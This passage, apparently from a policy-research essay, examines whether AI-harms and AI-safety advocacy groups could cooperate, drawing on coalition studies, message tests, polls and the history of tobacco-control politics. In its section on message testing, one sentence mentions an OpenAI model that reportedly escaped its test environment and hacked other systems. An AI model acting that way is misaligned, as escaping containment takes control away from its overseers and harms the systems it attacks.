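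The score measures vocabulary, so it can misclassify papers. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are ethics keywords, so a paper on regulating models that could help someone build a weapon would count as ethics or mixed, even if its author worried only about catastrophe. "Explainability" and "testing" are safety keywords, although researchers who study biased lending use them too. Misclassified governance and regulation papers matter most here because policy research is the kind of research closest to lobbying.

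One keyword from the other list is enough to make a paper mixed. Authors with many papers have more chances to use one, which may be why 51% of authors with two or more papers are mixed, compared with 9% of those with one. The collaboration percentages fit a network with two sides and no middle, so Roytburg and Miller presumably placed each mixed author on the side their papers leaned towards. They can't have left these authors out, because under this scoring a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together.

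The scoring also makes co-authors look alike, because a joint paper counts towards the scores of everyone who wrote it. Two people who write a safety paper together both move towards the safety side. Some of the 83.1% therefore comes from the scoring method, and shuffling the labels doesn't correct for it.

The choice of conferences may widen the gap further. Of the 6,442 papers, 1,349 came from two conferences on AI ethics and its social effects, and 112 came from the one specialised conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and company reports, which include important safety research. The remaining safety authors publish at academic conferences, and many of them may work on making chatbots refuse harmful requests without expecting a catastrophe.

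Even a perfect measure of co-authorship would be weak evidence about lobbying. People write papers with their supervisors, their students and others who use the same methods, but lobbyists can work together because they want the same bill. The California bill on catastrophic risk had one sponsor focused on safety and another that works on economic inequality, and they didn't need to share a research method. Roytburg and Miller describe their own result as a measure of social and institutional separation.

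### Coalitions in AI policy

Several researchers have looked for advocacy coalitions, or something similar, in AI policy. Whether they put harms-focused and safety-focused groups in the same coalition depends largely on the question they use to sort the groups.

AI harms groups and AI safety groups fall on the same side when they are sorted by how strictly they want to regulate AI. At a conference in August 2025, Müller-Perron (2025) and a co-author described two coalitions in US policy under President Biden: "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal regulation, and "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. The researchers used the first coalition's greater influence to explain why the United States had so few binding rules. AI Now and FLI both want binding rules, so both would be ethical regulationists under these definitions, even though they want the rules for different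 reasons.

Wang (2024), in *Game changer*, found a similar divide in congressional testimony and AI manifestos from 2023. Supporters of the technology emphasised innovation and economic benefits, while pro-rights groups prioritised "human rights and safety". However, Wang found several distinct groups on each side, so groups on the same side may not belong to the same coalition.

Lake, by contrast, sorted organisations by the topics they emphasised. Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, applied the advocacy coalition framework to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. Of 440 position papers, Lake kept the 326 that were in English and long enough to analyse. A set of rules matched words in each sentence to themes such as fundamental rights, liability and certification. An algorithm then sorted the papers into six clusters according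 to how much weight they gave each theme:

- a rights-oriented cluster, in which NGOs wrote about 44% of the papers
- an industry-oriented cluster, in which companies and business associations wrote about 70%
- a technical governance cluster, the largest, which included companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities
- three others, concerned with innovation, with medical and other sectoral safety, and with a mixture of themes

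None of the themes covers loss of control or catastrophe. The matching rules counted the word "safety", but the thesis's example of a match is a sentence about European regulation of medical devices. A group that warned about extinction would have matched the same rule as a medical device maker. If it also asked for audits and certification, it would probably have been placed in the technical governance cluster, while a group like AI Now would have been placed in the rights cluster. The method would then have separated the two kinds of group without measuring the belief that most divides them.

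The number of clusters is also partly a choice, since one of Lake's statistical checks favoured fewer than six. Lake treats the clusters as sets of similar texts and says they do not represent alliances.

The thesis suggests where cooperation might be worthwhile. Lake compared each cluster's themes with the Commission's 2020 policy paper and the 2024 AI Act. Between the two documents, policy moved furthest from the industry and innovation clusters, less far from the rights cluster, and least from the technical governance cluster. Demands that lawyers could turn into procedures, such as oversight and risk assessment, survived better than broad appeals to values. Harms-focused and safety-focused groups agree more on procedures than on values, so the demands they share may also be the easiest to write into law. But similar wording doesn't show that lobbying worked.

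*The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025) uses Chinese news reports from 2013 to 2023 to sort technology companies, civic groups and government bodies by what they thought AI policy was for. It does not distinguish harms-focused from safety-focused groups. Its main finding is that the dominant coalition's policy core beliefs shifted from using AI to modernise Chinese industry to leading global AI governance in competition with the United States. The change came after central and local governments became more involved. According to the advocacy coalition framework, policy core beliefs change slowly, so this shift is some evidence that they are less settled in a new subsystem.

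*Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics* (Stewart, Mullins and Greitens, 2025) describes its field as too new for clear coalitions. It analysed 130 comments that the White House received in 2021 and 2022 on technologies such as facial recognition. Non-profit interest groups filed 44 of the comments, but only one comment was joint, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Digital Democracy and the Consumer Federation of America, which all work on digital or consumer rights. Even groups with similar concerns mostly wrote alone. They may still have coordinated in private, and writing separately lets each group file up to ten pages of its own.

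### Comments and hearings

The White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025 drew far more responses. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 10,000, some 755 from organisations and the vast majority from individuals. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) compared the positions of different kinds of organisation by reading submissions and analysing the text by computer. Companies broadly supported American leadership and light regulation, though they were far from united. Civil society organisations emphasised risk mitigation, trust and accountability.

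Both kinds of AI group could call for risk mitigation and mean different things. A civil rights organisation may mean checking a hiring system for bias, while a safety-focused group may mean testing whether a model can help make a pathogen. If researchers code civil society as one category, their results can't show whether its members share a policy core or only a vocabulary.

Hearings offer even less material. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Only 21 people testified, and they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Senators choose their witnesses, so coding hearings partly measures whom they wanted to hear.

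### Several disagreements, not one distance

Roytburg and Miller's score puts every researcher on a single line between ethics and safety. Bristow and colleagues argue that no such line exists, because people disagree about many separate questions, such as whether AI will soon be able to do most economically useful work and whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic. Somebody can side with the safety camp on the first question and the ethics camp on the second. Bristow and colleagues also warn that conflict becomes more destructive when opinions sort into two exclusive groups, because this leaves fewer people whom both sides trust.

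The average distance between two groups can hide an important disagreement. Suppose two groups rate their agreement with five statements about AI policy from 0 to 10. If their answers differ by 1 on four statements and by 9 on the fifth, the average distance is 2.6. Another two groups that differ by 3 on every statement have an average distance of 3. The first pair is closer on average, but if the fifth statement is about halting superintelligence, they might be unable to run a joint campaign on it, though they could still work together easily on the other four.

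Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined where disagreements about AI come from. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic. The two arguments contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs on extinction, 37% of those on jobs and 26% of those on human relationships.

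The dispute over extinction was mainly about forecasts and causes. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. In the framework's terms, this is a disagreement about policy core beliefs, not deep values.

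The optimists on the podcast don't represent harms-focused groups well, though. AI Now may share LeCun's doubts about extinction, but it wants public control over the companies, which is a separate issue. Examining the evidence together also doesn't necessarily end a dispute about forecasts. Koçak and colleagues point to an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months and produced little agreement.

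### What a direct test would need

No published survey appears to cover both the beliefs and the partners of harms-focused and safety-focused organisations. The method exists, since the Swiss study of new subsystems collected data from organisations on both.

A survey of 20 AI harms groups and 20 AI safety groups would produce 780 pairs, 400 of which would contain one group of each kind. Each organisation would state its position on every important policy core question, including how likely loss of control is and who should regulate. It would also mark on a common list which of the others it had coordinated with, so that researchers could check whether both partners reported the tie. The survey would need to record other possible reasons for allying, such as common opponents, funders and venues. Asking about partnerships that an organisation had considered and rejected would help researchers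 study alliances that never formed.

If belief distance itself affects which groups work together, ties should become rarer as distance grows, even among pairs with the same opponent. If sharing an opponent matters more, ties between the two groups should become more common when Congress threatens state AI laws and disappear once the threat has passed. Testing this would take at least two rounds of measurement, one before such a fight and one after. Repeated rounds would also show whether groups' beliefs become more similar after they work together.

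Getting enough answers would be hard. In the European survey on contact between opponents, about 62% of organisations never replied. A similar response rate here would leave about 15 organisations and 105 pairs. With so few groups, readers might also guess which group gave which answer, and a director may not want donors to know that the organisation nearly joined forces with a rival.

Existing documents could provide a cheaper but rougher test. IFP, a Washington think tank, has used AI to extract the recommendations from all 10,068 Action Plan submissions into a searchable database. Researchers could use it to check whether organisations that made similar recommendations also sign the same letters. Lake proposes a similar test for Europe, which would combine the content of position papers with records of co-signatures and joint papers.

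Another possible measure is how much the evidence cited by the two groups overlaps. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 potential US regulations. Two groups that rely on the same studies may be closer than their slogans suggest. But organisations write comments to persuade officials, so they may leave out beliefs they expect officials to dislike, and extinction may be one of the first topics they drop.

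## Experiments and polls on whether the two messages conflict

A group might leave extinction out of its lobbying because of how officials react, but also because many people on the harms-focused side think that talk of extinction damages their cause. If they are right, a safety-focused ally's publicity works against harms-focused groups even when both sides want the same bill.

### The distraction argument

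In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* declared that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a charge that *Big bang, low bar* answered the next year. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that a focus on extinction "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". In steps, the argument is:

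1. Legislators, funders and journalists have limited attention and money for AI.
2. Talk of extinction attracts some of both.
3. Without that talk, the same attention and money would have gone to present harms.
4. So talk of extinction takes attention and money from present harms.

The first two steps are hard to deny, but the third is uncertain. The attention might otherwise have gone to subjects unrelated to AI. A frightening story might also get a legislator interested in AI for the first time, and they might then learn about biased lending.

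Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a more specific version of the distraction argument from critics' articles and interviews. According to this version, talk of extinction has four effects that distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take effort away from present harms.

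| Claimed effect of extinction talk | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Executives also dominated debates on tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down |
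| Companies steer public discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of this, and Google's chief executive publicly condemned his own company's biased images |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's 2023 order covered bias, fraud and job losses |

One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at FLI, so the assessment does not come from a neutral party, and some of the replies are weaker than others. The veto shows that Newsom was not distracted, but the California legislature had already spent time debating and passing the bill, and critics say that this kind of work takes time away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues also cite search data from 2023, in which interest in AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady as extinction risk gained attention. But interest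 in AI as a whole was rising, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the talk of extinction.

They concede some trade-offs. Cleaning biased or toxic text out of training data, for example, helps with present harms but might do little to prevent a loss of control.

The companies disagreed about this, so talk of extinction can't have suited every large one. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions.

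### Testing the argument on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on individual readers in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential risk. Others read five about present harms such as bias, five about AI's benefits, or none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing was uniform.

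Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The adjusted P values correct for this, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as significant.

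| Rating | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

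The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first study they raised it slightly. Readers in all groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

The fall of 0.42 in the second study comes closest to showing distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. That study's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is unlikely.

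These results are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least immediately afterwards. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of repeated coverage. The ratings also didn't force anyone to choose, since a reader can give both risks nine out of ten. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, a more cautious conclusion than the paper's title.

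### Funders, journalists and legislators

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators an open question. Those effects could differ because a committee with time for one hearing has to choose a subject, even if its members worry about both. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

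The evidence on funders is thin, but it doesn't suggest that funding for AI harms groups collapsed. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, it gave $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. But Ford has a long commitment to social justice, so it is one of the funders least likely to change course. A better test would cover funders that were new to AI and had no such commitment.

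Hoes and Gilardi note that alarmist coverage of AI often has existential themes. Their experiment can't show whether such stories displace other stories, because the researchers chose the headlines. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about a biased hiring system, so readers never get the chance to react to it.

Legislators do respond to the extinction message. ControlAI, a British safety-focused group, had no parliamentary contacts when it started in December 2024. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a sympathetic assessment, credits about three staff with persuading 125 members of the UK Parliament in sixteen months to sign a statement that recognised the risk of extinction and called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. This supports the second step of the distraction argument but not the third. Researchers could test the third step by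 checking how often signatories raised surveillance or discrimination before and after they signed, and comparing the change with that among similar members who did not sign.

The 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, which emphasised existential risk, is a better example for critics. Swoboda and colleagues think this emphasis was reasonable for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution. But the choice of subject mattered, because a government that hosts one AI summit may not soon host another on discrimination.

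### Which messages move people to act

Even if the two messages don't conflict in readers' minds, one may attract far more support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

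Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least with wording. Messages about existential risk scored lowest, and those about inequality, which is close to the concerns of many harms-focused groups, also did poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so not all of the safety-focused groups' concerns scored poorly.

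The method ranks messages against each other. Someone who found all 18 unconvincing still had to choose, so the scores don't show whether any message raised support for a law. Trippenbach and colleagues are worried about extinction and hope that campaigns about jobs and children will create public demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, but their experiment did not test whether this happens.

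A British trial came closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post, the research organisation Social Change Lab ran the trial in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index of how well each harm mobilised people, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

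The most mobilising theme in the British trial is awkward for an alliance, because some safety advocates think complaints about data centres' water use are greatly exaggerated. The jobs theme did much better in the American test than in the British one. The two studies measured different things in different countries, so advocates should be wary of choosing a theme from either alone.

Advice to one side can also undermine the other. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports three survey experiments on messages about bias in AI, conducted with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. An earlier pilot with 250 people tested definitions of AI. The two that worked best described AI as a process for finding patterns in data, and made people less inclined to think of it as conscious. That description helps explain biased lending, which depends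 on patterns in old data. Humans could lose control of AI without it being conscious, but people who think of AI as pattern-finding may find this harder to imagine. The FrameWorks Institute also advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm, which some warnings about extinction resemble.

One message that combined the two sides' concerns had some success in focus groups. In July and August 2026 the message-testing firm Engagious played messages on AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women and recorded their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence appealed to all the groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, moved to emerging ones such as the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended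 with future catastrophe. Focus groups can suggest a good message but can't measure how much it changes opinion in the population.

The order of that sequence may matter less as frightening events accumulate. In 2024, a headline about AI escaping control described something hypothetical. In the autumn of 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the attack on Hugging Face, then reached 681 in the week when an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These volunteers are a tiny and unusual part of the public, but they show that the extinction message can recruit people when the news makes it believable. Experiments from 2024 and 2025 could not have detected this.

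The same report describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who joined Pull the Plug after growing increasingly alarmed about catastrophic risk over a summer. Yet *One year of PauseAI UK* describes Pull the Plug as focused on existing harms, and counts its joint London march with PauseAI UK as a success for coalition building. People who join such groups may not separate the two messages as much as the organisations do.

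### What paired statements do to a poll

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), published in March alongside the institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Respondents chose between two visions. In Statement A, AI serves people, humans stay in charge, and society prevents concentrated power, protects children and privacy, and holds companies accountable. In Statement B, AI develops fast without heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred Statement A by 80% to 10%, and it had the support of 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters.

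The pairing inflates this majority. Statement A includes things that almost nobody opposes, such as protecting children, and mentions no drawbacks. Neither statement fits someone who wants both fast development and strong privacy rights. Statement A also hides differences among its supporters. Suppose that of 100 voters, 30 care only about children, 25 only about the power of companies and 25 only about human control, while the other 20 want fast development. Statement A would win by 80 to 20, although no part of it mattered to more than 30 people.

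The poll also asked about single principles, and 77% agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. 69 percent agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. Both sides' concerns therefore have majority support, but respondents did not have to give anything up to agree.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used a harder test, with forced choices that mostly set each option against the strongest objection to it. The institute asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, which is close to what safety-focused groups ask for. The institute also found that support for banning a data centre fell by 19 points when respondents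 could choose the same data centre with mandatory safeguards.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, found that they preferred rules even when the question named that drawback. Majority support for some kind of regulation therefore looks solid, though its size depends on the question asked. None of these polls shows that liking one side's programme would lead voters to accept the other's.

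### Child safety and human control as joint frames

Child safety is probably the most useful frame the two sides could share. It did well in the American message test, and it leads to concrete measures. In FLI's poll, 74% agreed that chatbots should be tested before release for dangers such as increased suicidal thoughts. Both kinds of group could support a law requiring such tests, and a regulator that tests chatbots for one danger might later test for others. Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging precedent. Campaigning after the death of a girl, Molly Russell, helped bring about the law, which now reaches well beyond her case, and the government has extended it to AI chatbots.

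A law about children and chatbots would not stop a lender's algorithm from rejecting people because of their race, or stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. If regulators and legislators go no further, both groups will have spent their effort on something that was not the main concern of either.

Human control is a broader frame that hides more disagreement. FLI's poll defined it as people deciding what to delegate to AI and being able to stop it, and 77% agreed. A safety-focused group might take that to mean an off switch that a powerful model cannot block. A civil rights group might take it to mean a bank employee who can overturn an algorithm's decision, and AI Now might ask why a few companies should have control. All three could sign the same letter, which is the kind of hollow agreement Stix and Maas warned about.

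A joint frame therefore helps both groups most when it comes with a specific measure. Child safety usually comes with one, while human control needs one added. The sequence that Engagious tested may be a better model for an alliance than either frame, because it covers present harms and catastrophe separately, so neither group has to pretend that its concern is the other's.

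## Case histories: tobacco control

The American campaign against smoking can help show whether an alliance survives once a bill is under negotiation and its opponents start to make offers, which polls and message tests can't show. The campaign lasted for decades, and lawsuits forced the cigarette companies to release millions of internal documents, so researchers can compare what the companies said in public with what they planned. The health groups in the campaign agreed that smoking kills and that the companies had hidden the danger, but in 1997 they split over whether to make a deal with them.

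### Local smoking rules and state preemption

The groups had quarrelled before. Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998), who were all active in the movement, recall that medical and health organisations used to concentrate on research, public education and helping smokers quit, while grassroots groups worked on legislation. The two sides had become more united by the late 1980s.

Much of the new legislation was local. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* notes that states have often adopted tobacco laws only after a critical mass of their towns and counties had done so. The cigarette companies responded by asking state legislatures to preempt local rules, so that one lobbying team in a state capital could stop dozens of town councils. *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption* reports that more than 31 states had some form of tobacco preemption at the peak in the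 1990s, and 23 still did in March 2018.

Advocates had learned from federal law how much preemption could hurt them. In 1965 Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets but barred states and towns from controlling cigarette advertising. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation*, argue that this blocked local action on advertising for decades, and that the warnings also helped the companies defend themselves in court. States could still act where Congress had left them free to, and several set fire safety standards for cigarettes while the industry was blocking a federal standard.

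Preemption also mattered because the states differed so much that a single national rule would have given the tobacco states a say over what Californians could do. Derthick, who studied tobacco policy as a case of American federalism, found that tobacco-growing and manufacturing states such as North Carolina and Kentucky defended the industry in Congress, while California and Massachusetts adopted strict rules early. In 2000 the cigarette tax was 2.5 cents a packet in Virginia and $1.11 in New York.

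Opposition to preemption became common ground in public health. The US government's national health goals for 2000 and 2010 both included removing preemption laws. But the health groups had become more united before preemption peaked, so the threat more likely kept them together than brought them together. The threat was also greater for local groups, whose main work could be ended by a state preemption law, than for national charities, which could go on lobbying Congress.

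Health groups also won smoke-free flights in Congress, on short routes in 1988 and on all routes by 2000, despite fierce opposition from the tobacco industry. Glantz and colleagues call this the movement's one unequivocal success in Congress and credit it to a united public health community. The measure was also simple and gave the groups little to disagree about.

### The secret talks of 1997

In 1994 Mississippi sued the cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating poor patients with smoking-related illnesses, and 41 states had sued by the end of 1997. When news of secret settlement talks came out in the summer of 1996, the health groups all condemned the talks. A second round began on 3 April 1997 at a hotel near Washington. According to ABA Journal's *Up in Smoke*, 35 lawyers, including a handful of state attorneys general, met the heads of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds. One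 health advocate was also there, Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, who was advising the attorneys general.

The deal they announced in June went far beyond the states' lawsuits. Multinational Monitor reported that the companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept limits on marketing and commit to cutting youth smoking by 60% within ten years. In return, the pending lawsuits would end and the companies' future liability would be capped. The deal would also have limited the powers of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress had to pass the deal into law before any of it could take effect.

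Supporters of the deal pointed out that the industry had lost only one case in nearly forty years of litigation. They thought the states' lawsuits had frightened investors enough to win concessions that no court could order. Opponents answered that the courts were beginning to turn against the companies and that other industries would ask for the same protection. Grassroots groups were making progress in states and towns and feared that lobbyists would slip preemption into a long federal bill.

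C. Everett Koop, a former US Surgeon General, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, led a committee that advised Congress on the deal. In July the committee concluded that the deal fell far short of sound policy. Koop and Kessler argued that the companies wanted to escape responsibility for past and future wrongdoing, weaken people's right to sue, limit federal oversight and look respectable. They urged Congress to choose a course with "no deals and no trades".

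Michael Pertschuk's *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) divides the opponents into two camps, according to *What Were They Smoking* (2001), a review in Washington Monthly of the consumer advocate's book. Koop and Kessler believed that Congress could pass a good law and kept pressing for a stronger one. The other camp, led by Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in California, wanted to bankrupt the industry. Its members expected Washington to dilute any reform, so they preferred state and local action. Some opponents handed out "wanted" posters with Myers's picture, accusing him of selling out public health.

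### Two coalitions and a failed bill

The split produced two rival coalitions. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids organised ENACT, which included the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Medical Association. ENACT promised to judge any bill by its overall effect on public health, which opponents took to mean that it would accept legal protection for the companies. Koop refused to be its spokesman because he thought it was settling for too little. In October 1997 the opponents formed Save Lives, Not Tobacco, which grew to more than 350 organisations, most of them state or local, but had very little money. The American Lung Association was the only large national health charity that rejected legal protection outright.

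Attempts to reunite the two sides failed, once in public. In February 1998 Koop and Kessler held a press conference to show a united front against legal protection. Five ENACT members surprised them by releasing a letter that said they could support a bill dealing with liability "in some limited way".

What happened next fits the cost-benefit account of alliances, in which a group has less reason to compromise when its chances of winning on its own improve. Between July 1997 and May 1998, Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled their own lawsuits for a total of $36 billion and gave the companies no special legal protection. Minnesota also won the release of the documents and limits on marketing. Each settlement made it harder for supporters of the national deal to argue that such concessions required giving up the right to sue.

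In spring 1998 Senator John McCain sponsored a bill that was tougher on the companies than the deal. It would have raised the cigarette tax by $1.10 over five years, penalised the companies if youth smoking did not fall, and capped their liability at $6.5 billion a year. The companies decided they would pay more for less protection. They withdrew their support and spent $40 million on advertisements that called the bill a tax increase.

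When two senators proposed removing the bill's liability protection for tobacco companies, some colleagues voted with them because they opposed the protection, and others because they expected the change to defeat the bill. Save Lives lobbied hard for the amendment, which put it on the same side as senators who wanted no tobacco law at all. The bill fell short of the 60 votes needed to end debate, and the Republican leadership withdrew it in June.

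Bloch and colleagues blame the defeat mainly on the industry's money and its Republican allies, but they call the health groups' division "a distinctly negative factor" and say the two coalitions wasted time fighting each other. Bloch had been an officer of Save Lives, and Daynard had represented people suing the industry. Their admission about the division is more credible because it implicates their own side.

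### Was the deal a missed opportunity?

Pertschuk thought the movement "blew the opportunity of a lifetime" and wrote his book largely to defend Myers. Shatenstein, in *Smoke in their eyes*, a review in *Tobacco Control*, accepts that Myers meant well but faults Pertschuk for passing over Myers's decision to join the talks secretly and without consulting his allies. Many of those allies felt betrayed, which made it hard for Myers to lead them afterwards. Pertschuk himself concedes that Myers left important advocates uninformed.

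In November 1998, after the bill's defeat, the remaining 46 states settled with the companies for $206 billion over 25 years. Together with the four earlier settlements, that came to about two-thirds of the money in the 1997 deal, and people harmed by smoking could still sue. But *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost* (2004), a news report in a cancer journal, notes that apart from creating a foundation for public education, the agreement did not restrict how states spent the money. Washington Monthly complains that states used it to repair roads and balance their budgets.

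Givel and Glantz (2004), in *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry*, compared the 1997 deal with what advocates had won in the six years since. They found that advocates had won many of the deal's policies and several that went further. The main exception was FDA regulation. The Chicago Sun-Times article *Tobacco Settlement Has Failed to Clear the Air* (2003) reported that about 1,650 communities restricted smoking in public, over 20% more than in 1998.

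Glantz had led the opposition, so this study is one side's evaluation of its own position. It also can't show how many people would have stopped smoking sooner under the McCain bill, which included a large tax increase and would have brought in FDA rules eleven years earlier. The deal's opponents were right that other routes existed, but that doesn't prove those routes saved more lives.

The rift among the large national organisations ended before the argument about it did. By June 2001 the American Lung Association was working with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association against loopholes in a bill that suited Philip Morris. No later proposal offered tobacco companies the broad legal protection that had divided the organisations. Glantz and Myers were still on opposite sides in 2009.

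### Why Philip Morris asked for regulation

In 1996 the FDA claimed the power to regulate cigarettes, and tobacco companies sued. The Supreme Court ruled in March 2000 that Congress had never given the agency that power. Philip Morris, which had fought the case, then began to campaign for FDA regulation.

McDaniel and Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* uses about 3,000 company documents to explain why the company sought regulation. Executives wanted to end the company's isolation and be seen as running a normal business. They also thought that some regulation was inevitable and that a Republican Congress would write a milder law than a later Democratic one. A 2001 company poll found that the share of adults with an unfavourable view of Philip Morris fell from 50% to 35% when they learned that it supported regulation. UCSF's *Study Shows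 Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005) gives another reason for caution, reporting that 63% of the public in the company's own research thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe.

Philip Morris had been trying to divide the health groups since 1995, through a plan called Project Sunrise. The company planned to work with advocates it considered moderate and portray the rest as extremists. One aim, quoted from a company document in TobaccoTactics' *Project Sunrise*, was to "drive a wedge between various anti groups". The plan probably didn't cause the 1997 split, which grew out of old differences and Myers's secrecy. Some of the company's approaches also failed. The youth organisation 4-H accepted its money for an anti-smoking programme in 1998, but many state and local 4-H clubs refused to take part.

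### The 2009 law

Congress debated bills on FDA regulation of tobacco for most of a decade. *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Burrows, 2007), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the main one as the product of months of negotiation in which lawmakers tried to balance the interests of public health groups and Philip Morris. It passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, and both chambers agreed on it in June 2009.

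Myers wrote in *FDA legislation* (2007) that 63 national health organisations supported the bill and every tobacco company except Philip Morris opposed it. Myers argued that Philip Morris, not the health groups, had changed position, since the groups had opposed the weaker bills that the company backed in 2001. A comparison of the final law with what the company wanted in 2001 mostly supports this argument.

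| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted around 2001 | The 2009 law |
|---|---|---|
| Health warnings | Text only, on a quarter of the packet | Pictures, on half of the front and back |
| Words such as "light" | Permission to keep using them | A ban |
| State and local powers | The 1965 preemption clause left in place | States and towns may restrict advertising, but may not set product standards |
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | The FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
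| Cigarettes sold as less risky | A test based on the benefit to individual smokers | The maker must first show that the product reduces disease as people actually use it |

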